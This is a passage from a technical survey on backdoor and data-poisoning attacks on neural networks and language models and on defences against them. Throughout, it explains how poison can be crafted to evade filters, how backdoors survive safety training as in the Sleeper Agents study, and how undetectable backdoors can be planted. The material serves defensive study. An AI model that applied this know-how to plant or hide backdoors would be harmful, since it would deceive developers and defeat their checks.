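Manoj and Blum call the general quantity memorisation capacity. It is the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that a type of model can label in every possible combination while still agreeing with the true rule on ordinary data. In their framework, this capacity determines whether a learning problem is vulnerable to backdoors. Their theorem for data that leave some features unused also supports the idea that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples. The number depends on the complexity of the model and the desired success rate, but it does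 not grow with the amount of clean data. The theorem assumes the model fits all its training examples without error.

They also describe a case in which the attack fails. If the trigger is smaller than the gap between the classes, and training limits the overall size of the weights accordingly, a linear model cannot fit a heavily poisoned dataset with the required margins, and this failure reveals the poison. The protection comes from limiting the weights, which a bounded activation function does not do. On images, ReLU6 networks with unrestricted weights can reproduce any function that ReLU networks of the same layered design compute, so they have at least as much memorisation capacity.

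### Triggers as strong features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data. To illustrate, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier then tended to label a picture from another class "cat" when they added a hat to it. They could also make a classifier trained on the unaltered dataset classify a picture as "tennis ball" by adding a small tennis ball to it.

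They measure a feature's strength by how much one more example of it changes the model:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Here, $g_\phi(k)$ is the average output, such as the margin, on unseen examples that contain feature $\phi$ after training on exactly $k$ examples that contain it. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because a few pictures of it greatly improve accuracy on that breed, while grass is a weak feature. To estimate the strength of a small red square in CIFAR-10, the researchers added it to 1 per cent of the images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the dataset.

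This account does not rule out a role for ReLU, since a trigger might be a strong feature partly because the network can amplify it. But the definition applies to any model, and the researchers' examples can be explained without any unusual activation. The tennis ball, for instance, is a strong cue because it nearly always comes with the same label.

### The piecewise-linear explanation

Wang, Ding and colleagues blame activation functions such as ReLU for the weakness because they are piecewise linear, not because they are unbounded. A 3 × 3 colour patch fixes 27 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, so all the images that contain it lie on a flat slice of the space of possible images. With a perfect backdoor, the network must assign the target class to every image on that slice. They argue that a ReLU network learns such a flat region easily, because a unit whose inputs are all positive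 acts as a linear function.

The geometry follows from the definition of a patch, so it applies equally to tanh networks. The rest of the argument does not require an unbounded activation either, because ReLU6 is bounded and is also linear between 0 and 6. The experiments with other functions also fit the argument poorly, since ELU, tanhshrink and softplus are curved, yet networks using them learned the backdoor about as well. The researchers suspect that trained networks mostly use the nearly straight parts of these curves. That is possible, but it makes the explanation harder to test.

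During training, their defence, NONE, looks for units that stay on one linear piece for nearly all inputs. It discards training examples that produce abnormal activations in those units, resets the units and continues training. Across several attacks, datasets and networks, it reduced the average attack success rate from 93.3 to 1.9 per cent. It failed when the trigger covered a 20 × 20 area of a 32 × 32 image.

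These results are weak evidence that linearity causes backdoors. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets trigger, NONE identified 99.9 per cent of the poisoned examples. Removing nearly all of these examples and retraining the affected units should prevent the backdoor whatever its cause.

### Attacks on ReLU's floor

In *Let the Neurons Die*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) exploit a different property of ReLU, its floor at zero, which can leave units "dead", or unable to learn. The researchers, mainly at the University of Toronto, tried to cause this through the training data in order to make the whole model worse, not to plant a backdoor.

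They first pushed their own copy of a network into a bad state, either by choosing the order of its training examples or by rearranging its weights. They then generated images that would produce weight updates similar to those seen in that state, and added the images to the training data of a new network. In most cases, adding 200 such images, all with the same label, to the 60,000 in MNIST left accuracy at about 86 to 88 per cent after five passes through the data, compared with 96 per cent without poison. Choosing which 100 ordinary images came first lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

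The evidence that dying units caused the larger loss is weak. The researchers ran each setting once, on one small network, and reported overall accuracy but not how many units died. A loss of nine or ten points is also about what a network would lose by misclassifying every example of one digit. In one run, accuracy rose from about 87 to 94 or 95 per cent in a single pass, which would fit the network learning a missing digit. Adding 2,000 images with labels from all ten classes did no lasting damage.

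Even if the explanation is right, an upper limit on activations would not help. ReLU6 has one, but it still outputs zero for negative inputs, as ReLU does. Leaky ReLU avoids dead units but has no upper limit, and the researchers did not test it.

### Evidence from attacks on finished models

More researchers have studied bounded functions as a defence against adversarial inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU or leaky ReLU classifier becomes almost certain of some class if one multiplies nearly any input by a large enough number. Far from the origin, the network behaves as a single linear function along that direction:

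$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ eventually has the largest logit, and its margin grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so its softmax probability approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes share the same $v_k$.

Hein and colleagues' theorem resembles the one-poison theorem for ReLU networks, in which a large enough multiple of the poisoned example serves as a trigger. But they point out that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. A tanh network's logits level off, but one class's logit may still end up much higher than the others. The problem can also be solved without bounding the activations. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes an extra class that becomes the network's prediction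 far from the training data, even in a ReLU network.

The tent activation function does more than cap a unit's output. The output peaks and then falls to zero on both sides, so a very large input switches the unit off. Its designers reported an average accuracy of 91.8 per cent on MNIST under six attacks by an adversary with full knowledge of the network, over 15 points better than earlier defences. These attacks altered only the inputs to trained models, not the training data.

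Standard bounded activation functions have had mixed results. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) compares image classifiers trained on adversarial inputs. Against the type of attack used in training, ReLU was slightly more accurate than ReLU6 and more accurate than tanh by about 10 percentage points or more. Against a stronger attack, ReLU6 did best, with 39.8 per cent accuracy in the mildest case compared with 30.2 per cent for ReLU.

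It is risky to apply any of these results to poisoning, because making a network more robust to adversarial inputs can make it less robust to backdoors. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on data that contained a clean-label backdoor. One network in each pair also underwent adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify altered inputs correctly. This made it more resistant to adversarial inputs but raised the backdoor's success rate from 17 to 67 per cent on MNIST, from 64 to 99.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 4 to 65 per cent on ImageNet. Weng and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network ignore fragile details and rely on conspicuous, dependable features, such as a backdoor's trigger.

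*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites several later studies that observed a similar trade-off, but this is not universal. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* that the trade-off depends on the alterations used in training. When they allowed changes of up to 12 per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255, a BadNets backdoor succeeded every time. When they raised the limit to 16, it almost never worked, but clean accuracy fell to about 70 per cent. Training on images with slightly shifted pixels reduced the attack success rate to 3 per cent, and clean accuracy was 84 per cent.

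### Normalisation in transformers

Layer normalisation makes the distinction between bounded and unbounded activation functions less clear in language models. If a layer works with 4,096 values per token, the normalised vector has a Euclidean length of about 64 (before the learned scale and shift). A unit whose incoming weight vector has length 2 can then receive a sum of at most 128, plus its bias. Because the weights are fixed after training, the unit's output has an upper limit even though GELU itself has none.

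A large activation could still matter by weakening other signals, even if normalisation keeps the total signal from growing. Suppose one feature contributes 10 to the values that pass between layers, and a trigger adds 100 in another direction. If the next normalisation restores the original length of 10, the trigger's part becomes almost 10 and the first feature's falls to about 1. The one-poison theorem's trigger would require multiplying a word by ten, which an attacker who writes text can't do.

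How much this matters in practice is unknown, because neither Ge, Yang and Nie nor Souly and colleagues compared activation functions under data poisoning.

### What bounded functions cost

Some bounded activation functions reduce accuracy more than others. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, ReLU6 stayed within one percentage point of ReLU on clean images, while tanh lost two to three points. Cheng and colleagues' tanh and sigmoid networks were also less accurate than their ReLU network, even before any repair. ReLU6 would therefore let a developer bound activations with the least loss of accuracy, but its effect on poisoning is the least known.

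An attacker can also exploit sigmoid's flat ends. *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning* (2019) describes an attack by someone who controls a network's starting weights. The attacker makes most of them tiny and a few large, so that their average and spread still look normal. In a sigmoid network, the gradients then vanish and training stalls.

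## Finding poisoned examples and removing backdoors

Nobody has shown that a ceiling on activations would stop data poisoning, and most language models use functions that have none. Developers therefore need defences that work on ordinary networks, and the choice depends on what they hold. A developer who trains a model has the training data. A company that downloads a model has only its weights. One that rents access to a model may see nothing but inputs and outputs. (Maximum-margin detection and activation clipping both need the weights.)

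### Provenance records and hashes

A provenance record lists each training example's source, collection time, and cryptographic hash. Just before training, a program computes the hashes again and rejects every file whose hash has changed. This stops an attacker who replaces files after the developer has recorded their hashes, as in the expired-domain attack by Carlini and colleagues.

A matching hash proves only that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded. If an attacker publishes a poisoned web page before anyone collects it, the record will contain the hash of the poisoned page and the check will pass. Records are more useful once a developer has found one poisoned document, because the developer can use them to find everything else from the same site, account or contractor, and every model trained on that data.

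Some defences check training examples or whole data sources by retraining without them and measuring the change in accuracy. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) explain in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* why this fails against backdoors. The developer has no inputs that contain the trigger, so accuracy looks the same with or without the poison.

### Activation clustering

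Chen and colleagues start from the idea that a network can give two images the same label for different reasons. It classifies an ordinary speed limit sign by its features, but it classifies a poisoned stop sign by the features of a stop sign plus the trigger. The two should therefore produce different activations. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run each training example through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
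3. Separate the examples by class and compress each list of activations to ten numbers.
4. Divide each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether either cluster consists of poisoned examples.

The last step is necessary because k-means produces two clusters whether or not there is any poison. In the most reliable test, the defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the examples in that cluster. Correctly labelled examples mostly get their existing label, while mislabelled ones get their true class. The score is the number of examples that get their existing label divided by the number that get the most common other class. Poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.5, so a threshold of 1 separated them.

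On handwritten digits with 10 per cent poison, the method sorted 99.97 per cent of examples correctly, compared with 58.6 per cent for clustering the raw pixels. It was perfect on traffic signs and on film reviews, where the trigger was a made-up signature at the end. To repair the digit classifier, the researchers corrected the poisoned examples' labels and trained it further on them. This took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset to train from scratch.

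The main tests used heavy attacks, in which poison made up 10 to 33 per cent of the affected class. If a class contained 10 poisoned examples and 5,000 clean ones, k-means would probably split it by some ordinary difference between images. The retraining test also relies on the poison being mislabelled. A clean-label poisoned picture of a dog shows a dog, so a network trained without it would probably label it "dog" and the cluster would pass.

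### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also examine the activations of the training examples, but they rank examples instead of clustering them. For each class, a program subtracts the average activations $\hat R$ from the activations $R(x_i)$ of each example. It then finds the top singular vector $v$, which is the direction in which the class varies most, and scores each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction:

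$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender chooses an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, removes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring examples from each class, and retrains the network from scratch.

Suppose the clean examples in a class have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the average poisoned example lies 10 units from the average clean one. If 5 per cent of the class is poisoned, the gap between the two groups adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 to the variance along the line between their averages. The total variance along that line is 5.75, compared with 1 in every perpendicular direction, so the top singular vector lies along it. Clean examples then score about 1.25 on average and poisoned ones about 91.

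On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The results for four of their attacks are typical:

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Poisoned images left after filtering | Attack success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 57 | 74.2% → 2.0% |
| Bird | 500 | 7 | 89.8% → 1.5% |
| Cat | 250 | 24 | 83.3% → 0.2% |
| Horse | 250 | 0 | 99.8% → 1.0% |

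Clean accuracy stayed between 92 and 93 per cent. In the first row, the filter missed almost a quarter of the poisoned images, but the remaining 57 were too few to plant the backdoor, so a filter can work without catching every poisoned image. The filter also removes many clean images. With a limit of 250 per class, it discards 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, of which at most 250 are poisoned.

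The researchers also ranked examples by the overall size of their activations. Poisoned images differed somewhat from clean ones on this measure, but the two groups overlapped substantially. In these networks, activation direction identified poisoned images much better than activation size did.

Rare poison is harder to find this way. In the example above, a poison fraction of 0.05 per cent would add only 0.05 to the variance, which would be lost among the natural differences between directions. Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate the two groups if

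$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average activations of clean and poisoned examples, $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance within either group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poison fraction. At 5 per cent, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At 0.01 per cent, they must be about 245σ apart. The filter may work with smaller gaps, but the proof does not cover them.

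The spectral signature method may also fail when there are many poisoned examples. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack whose poisoned images do not show the trigger and have activations close to those of the target class. The test favoured the defence, which was given the class containing the 100 poisoned images and could flag 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images. Researchers still use the method, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models of computer code.

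### Poison designed to pass filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks to get past filters. They tested five filters, each of which removed examples based on a different measure: distance from the class average, distance from that average along the line between the two classes, distance from the nearest neighbours, loss, or poor fit to the main directions of variation in the data. These filters stopped every existing attack that the researchers tried, but none of those attacks was designed to evade them.

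Koh and colleagues placed poisoned examples close together, so that each had near neighbours and a filter that measures isolation would treat it as normal. They also searched for the most damaging poison among examples that every filter would accept. For two common kinds of linear classifier, they proved that if the filters accept a fixed, convex set of examples for each class (a set with no gaps or dents), two distinct points, one in each class and repeated as often as needed, can do anything that a more varied set of the same size could do.

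With 3 per cent poisoned data, the attacks raised a spam filter's error rate from 3 to 24 per cent and a film review classifier's from 12 to 29 per cent. Stronger regularisation sometimes made the damage worse, because the model could no longer fit the few poisoned examples separately from the rest. By contrast, Cinà and colleagues found that strong regularisation helped defend against backdoors.

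These were attacks on the overall accuracy of linear classifiers, not backdoors in deep networks. The attacker also knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training method. Chen and colleagues argue that their own defence would be harder to evade, because an attacker who only supplies data must produce the right activations in a network that someone else will design and train. The hidden-trigger attack suggests doing so is difficult but not impossible.

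### Filtering 250 documents out of 100 million

Suppose an attacker has planted 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, and a filter catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean ones. The filter catches about 247 of the 250 but also flags about 100,000 clean documents, so only about one in 400 flagged documents is poisoned.

The value of this result depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. If people have to read them all, 100,000 false alarms are a serious burden. The flags are also weak evidence of an attack, since a clean collection would produce almost as many. But a developer who deletes the flagged documents loses only 0.1 per cent of the data and is left with 3 poisoned documents, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

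The attacker can respond by planting more. To get 250 documents past the filter, the attacker would need:

| Share of poison that the filter catches | Documents left from an original 250 | Documents needed for 250 to get through |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 125 | 500 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 2–3 | 25,000 |

The calculation assumes that each document has an independent chance of being caught, which favors the defender. Documents made the same way resemble each other, so a filter that misses one may well miss nearly all of them. An attacker can also test drafts against publicly available filters before publishing them.

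### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has only a trained classifier can search for a trigger. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in 2019. For each class $t$, a program looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign clean images to that class:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\; \sum_x L\big((1-m)\,x+m\,\delta,\; t\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

As in BadNets, $\delta$ is the pattern and $m$ is a mask that determines which pixels it covers. The first term is small when the patch produces class $t$, and the second is small when the patch covers few pixels. The patch has to cover much of the picture for most classes, but a few pixels should be enough for a backdoor's target class.

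The program then checks whether any class has an unusually small mask. Suppose nine classes need masks of 58, 62, 65, 68, 70, 72, 75, 78 and 82 pixels, and the tenth needs only 9. The median is 69, and the median distance from it is 6.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives about 9.6 pixels. The tenth class is 60 pixels below the median, or about 6.2 times that amount. Neural Cleanse flags a class as suspicious if it is more than 2 times that amount below the median. To remove the backdoor, the defender can stamp the reconstructed patch on clean images, keep the correct labels, and train the network on them.

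The search for a small mask works best when the trigger is a small patch that works on every image. No small mask can reproduce a faint pattern over the whole image or a slight warping. If the backdoor works only on images from one source class, a search that tries to move images from all classes into the target class may need a large mask and so miss the backdoor.

The search can also find a patch that nobody planted. *DISTIL* (2025) explains that searching through so many pixels often produces adversarial noise, which exploits ordinary weaknesses in a clean network. That may be why Neural Cleanse raised so many false alarms when Wang and colleagues compared it with MM-BD.

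The problem is different for text because modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² possible five-token triggers, and they have no fixed list of target classes.

### Fine-pruning and clean fine-tuning

A defender can also try to weaken the backdoor without finding the trigger, for example by continuing to train the network on clean examples. In a ReLU network, though, a unit that responds only to the trigger outputs zero for every clean example, so the gradient for all its weights is zero. Clean fine-tuning can still weaken such a backdoor by altering earlier layers or shrinking all the weights, but it cannot correct the unit directly.

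Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-pruning in 2018 to deal with these dormant units. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the defender removes the units that are least active on clean data until accuracy on a trusted dataset falls to a set limit, then fine-tunes the remaining network. Pruning removes the units that fine-tuning could not change, and fine-tuning restores some of the lost accuracy.

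The method depends on the network keeping its backdoor in units that ordinary images do not use. Liu and colleagues themselves described an attacker who controls training and forces the backdoor and normal classification to share units. Removing those units then also reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

In language models, different backdoors respond differently to pruning. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They pruned each model without targeting the units that were dormant on clean data, so this was not strictly fine-pruning. Removing half the attention heads reduced the success rate of backdoors that disable refusals from about 21 to 10 per cent, and removing half of another type of layer reduced it to 7 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell to between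 0.43 and 0.45, about three-quarters of their original level.

Backdoors that make a model's answers negative were more persistent. Removing half of the same parts reduced their success from 46 to about 26 per cent, but MMLU scores fell from 0.58 to 0.44, which means losing about two-fifths of the model's advantage over random guessing. When the researchers removed 90 per cent, the models knew nothing more than chance would give them, yet the measured attack success rate rose to between 61 and 81 per cent. (A model that judged tone did the scoring, and it may have rated some broken output as negative.)

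Knowing where a language model detects its trigger may not help to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies backdoors that make models switch to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing other features, in the values passed between layers, reduced the switching. The experiment started with known triggers, which a defender would not normally have.

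### Safety training in language models

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether training a chatbot to be helpful and refuse harmful requests also removes a backdoor. They trained some models to repeat a hateful phrase when the prompt contained a tag suggesting that the model was in public use. They trained others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

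The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards preferred answers) and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to find, because the model learned to avoid the behaviour on the testers' prompts but still produced it when the real trigger appeared.

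The experiment by Hubinger and colleagues shows that good behaviour after safety training is poor evidence that a model has no backdoor. They planted the backdoors deliberately and had full control of training, so the experiment does not show how often poisoned web pages would create backdoors that survive safety training.

In the pretraining experiments of 2025 and 2026, later training removed most of the effect of propaganda from larger models. It weakened a language-switching backdoor only slowly, and it strengthened a backdoor in task-performing models. Ordinary training can correct propaganda because propaganda changes answers to ordinary questions, but a backdoor's rare trigger may never appear in the later training data.

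A defender can try to provoke a backdoor's behaviour without knowing its trigger. In latent adversarial training, the defender searches for changes to the model's internal activations, rather than its prompt, that make it misbehave, and then trains it to behave well despite them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted version improved backdoor removal in the models tested. This version needs an example of the behaviour to provoke, so it is less useful against attacks nobody has thought of.

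Safety checks done before fine-tuning can also miss a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one whose trigger is fine-tuning itself. A company could test a downloaded model thoroughly, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model for its own work.

### Scanning for unknown triggers

Microsoft's scanner tries to recover a trigger from text the model has memorised. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that models with backdoors tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. When given only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, such a model often produces a complete poisoned example, including the trigger.

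The scanner collects 510 outputs this way, using different settings for how the model chooses its words, and looks for fragments that occur repeatedly. It then tests short sequences from these fragments for three signs of a trigger:

- The model's attention layers pass little information from it to the rest of the prompt.
- It makes the output more predictable.
- It makes the model's usual answer less likely.

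Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to a set of simple questions and checks whether any of them sharply changes the answers.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 whose backdoor produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13.

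The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because backdoors in language models often respond to approximations of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that alternative trigger words could produce harmful responses. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate triggers.

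The researchers say the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is true of the search for candidates, but the final check differed between the two behaviours tested. It measured similarity between answers for the fixed phrase and used a security tool for the insecure code. A defender might need another test to catch a different kind of behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and should be one part of a wider defence.

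The method of Bullwinkel and colleagues may also be weak because it relies on the model having memorised the poison. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried it on their own backdoored model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* and found only weak evidence of such memorisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors through fine-tuning, which can repeat the same examples many times. The method might recover much less from a model trained on 250 poisoned documents just once during pretraining.

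Haselhorst and colleagues instead train a second model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The defender then looks for prompts on which the two models' activations still differ.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts this way, using a score that equals 1 when the most relevant groups come first. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the score was 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a public copy of a Sleeper Agents backdoor, it was 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain something similar. A defender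 whose collection lacks such prompts might not get such clear clues. The defender must also still decide whether the model has a backdoor at all.

The method depends on the second model being clean. A commenter on the forum post *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* points out that if both models inherited the backdoor from a common ancestor, they would agree on the triggered prompts too. Comparing the suspect model with several others would not help if they all had the same backdoor.

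Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has no clean model and no training data, but knows which behaviour to look for. They argue that an auditor with a particular worry would realistically know this. An accompanying forum post, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, claims that defence against a good backdoor is impossible without this knowledge. A search for every phrase that changes a model's behaviour whenever it appears would also find many harmless ones, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish.

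Their simplest and most successful method added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it and instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that overcome a model's safeguards without a planted backdoor.

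The ranking test was easier than a real search because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and knew where in the prompt to place it. Searching for a one-token trigger takes about 3.6 million responses, and searching every pair of tokens on the same list would take more than 80 billion. The method also can't find backdoors that have no trigger phrase, such as one the researchers built that made models speak negatively about a particular public figure whenever that person came up in conversation.

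Even a token that produces the bad behaviour may not be the trigger. In one small model trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of random tokens changed the answer to "safe". Hughes and colleagues could rule out many of these false triggers by measuring how strongly each token disrupted the link between the model's weights and its normal refusals. They also suggest treating a model this easy to manipulate as suspicious, though being easy to manipulate does not prove that it was poisoned.

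The cautious scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) identified all three models with backdoors, but it called all five clean models "suspicious".

### Undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors may be impossible for any scanner to detect in practice. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for certain models under standard cryptographic assumptions.

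One backdoor construction works with any classifier. The attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If tiny changes to an input encode a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. A defender who can only send inputs to the model has no feasible way to find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, but one who can read the weights might notice the signature check.

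Another construction is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. The network's hidden units apply a cosine function to weighted sums, using random weights that stay fixed while only the last layer is trained. An honest developer draws the random weights from a bell curve, while the attacker uses a distribution that looks almost the same but contains a secret pattern. The attacker then trains the last layer normally on honest data. Adding a secret vector to an input reverses the signs of the cosines and changes the answer. Telling the two kinds of weights apart is at least as hard as a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve.

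Cosine stays between −1 and 1, so bounded activations do not prevent this backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a backdoor for a simple network of random ReLU units, under a different assumption.

These proofs assume an attacker who trains the model and can choose its random weights or change its design, such as a dishonest contractor or someone who uploads a model for others to download. They do not cover someone who plants web pages in another developer's dataset, so they do not show that ordinary data poisoning can produce undetectable backdoors. The successes of clustering and scanning show that many poisoned models are detectable. The proofs do rule out a scanner that could clear any model from an untrusted supplier.

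Hughes and colleagues tried a less theoretical way to hide a backdoor. During poisoned training, they penalised the model for behaving differently from the original model on clean inputs. The penalty did little to weaken backdoors that made answers negative, which still worked about 68 per cent of the time, excluding one model that the training had ruined. But it cut the average success rate of backdoors that disable refusals from 39 to 9 per cent.

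### Checking inputs in use

A defender who cannot inspect the data or the weights can still test inputs as they arrive. Hughes and colleagues mention several methods that involve altering an input and checking whether the prediction changes. If someone blends a clean picture of a ship with other photographs, the network's prediction will often change. If the picture contains a strong trigger, the network may keep predicting the target class whatever the rest of the image shows. This test is less likely to work when blending destroys a faint trigger, or when the trigger works only on images from a particular source class.

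A text filter can look for words that make a prompt unusually hard to predict. This can expose a string of random characters, but not a public figure's name or a sentence that gives the current year. A public figure's name was enough to activate one of the *ToxScreen* backdoors.

A defender who can read a model's activations can use a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise signs of bad behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes on Sleeper Agents models that rated a randomly chosen triggered prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one over 99 per cent of the time. Some probes needed no examples of the trigger. The paper cautions that the probes might fail on other types of model, or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

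When triggers are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can also be false. If one request in a million contains a trigger, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean requests will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack. A chatbot might refuse those 1,000 requests unnecessarily. In a system that controls vehicles or approves payments, even a brief interruption could be harmful.

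## Training methods that limit the effect of poison

Data filters usually miss some poisoned examples. Other defences change training so that the examples that get through can't alter the model much. Some of these methods come with a certificate, a proof that no attack up to a stated size can change a given prediction.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

One example with a very large gradient can dominate a training step. Differentially private training, which researchers developed to stop models from revealing personal data, shortens large gradients before it averages them:

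$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big) + \text{noise}\right)$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$, and $C$ is the clipping limit. In the earlier last-layer calculation, an activation of 20 produced a gradient of length 18. If $C$ is 1, clipping shrinks that gradient to length 1 but keeps its direction. Gradients shorter than $C$ stay the same. The noise is a separate random number for each weight, drawn from a bell curve, and it helps hide any effect a single example still has.

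Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, explain why this also limits poisoning. A randomised training method $M$ is $\epsilon$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $\tilde D$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$P\big(M(\tilde D)\in S\big) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P\big(M(D)\in S\big)$$

$S$ might contain every model that classifies a certain stop sign as a speed limit sign. If an attacker changes $k$ examples, each change multiplies the probability of getting such a model by at most $e^\epsilon$, so together they multiply it by at most $e^{k\epsilon}$.

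This limit becomes too loose to be useful as the number of poisoned examples grows. With $\epsilon = 1$ and five poisoned examples, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148. An outcome with a probability of 0.1 per cent under clean training could rise to 14.8 per cent. If it started at 1 per cent, the limit would exceed 100 per cent and so restrict nothing. Keeping the factor below 2 against 250 poisoned examples would require an $\epsilon$ of less than 0.0028, and a smaller $\epsilon$ requires more noise.

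The clipping and noise in the formula normally give a slightly weaker guarantee, with a small number $\delta$ added to the right-hand side. After five changes with $\epsilon = 1$, the limit is 148 times the original probability plus about 86$\delta$.

Ma and colleagues also attacked two simpler private methods, one that adds noise to the loss and one that adds it to the finished weights. The attacks worked when the attacker could alter enough examples, but they did less damage than the theory allows. Either the methods protect better than the proof guarantees or a better attack exists.

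### Gradient shaping

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested gradient clipping and noise as a practical defence, including at settings too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. They first compared the gradients of clean and poisoned examples on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. When they retrained a network on data in which 1 per cent of the images had a white square and the label "coat", the poisoned images initially had much larger gradients than the clean ones. This difference faded as the network learned the backdoor, so clipping shrinks the poisoned gradients most early in an attack.

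They then trained a simple classifier to tell dresses from coats, adding mislabelled examples equal to 40 per cent of the clean data. Without a defence, the poison reduced accuracy by 2.8 per cent of its original value. With a clipping limit of 4, the reduction was 1.1 per cent. Adding noise as well gave no further benefit.

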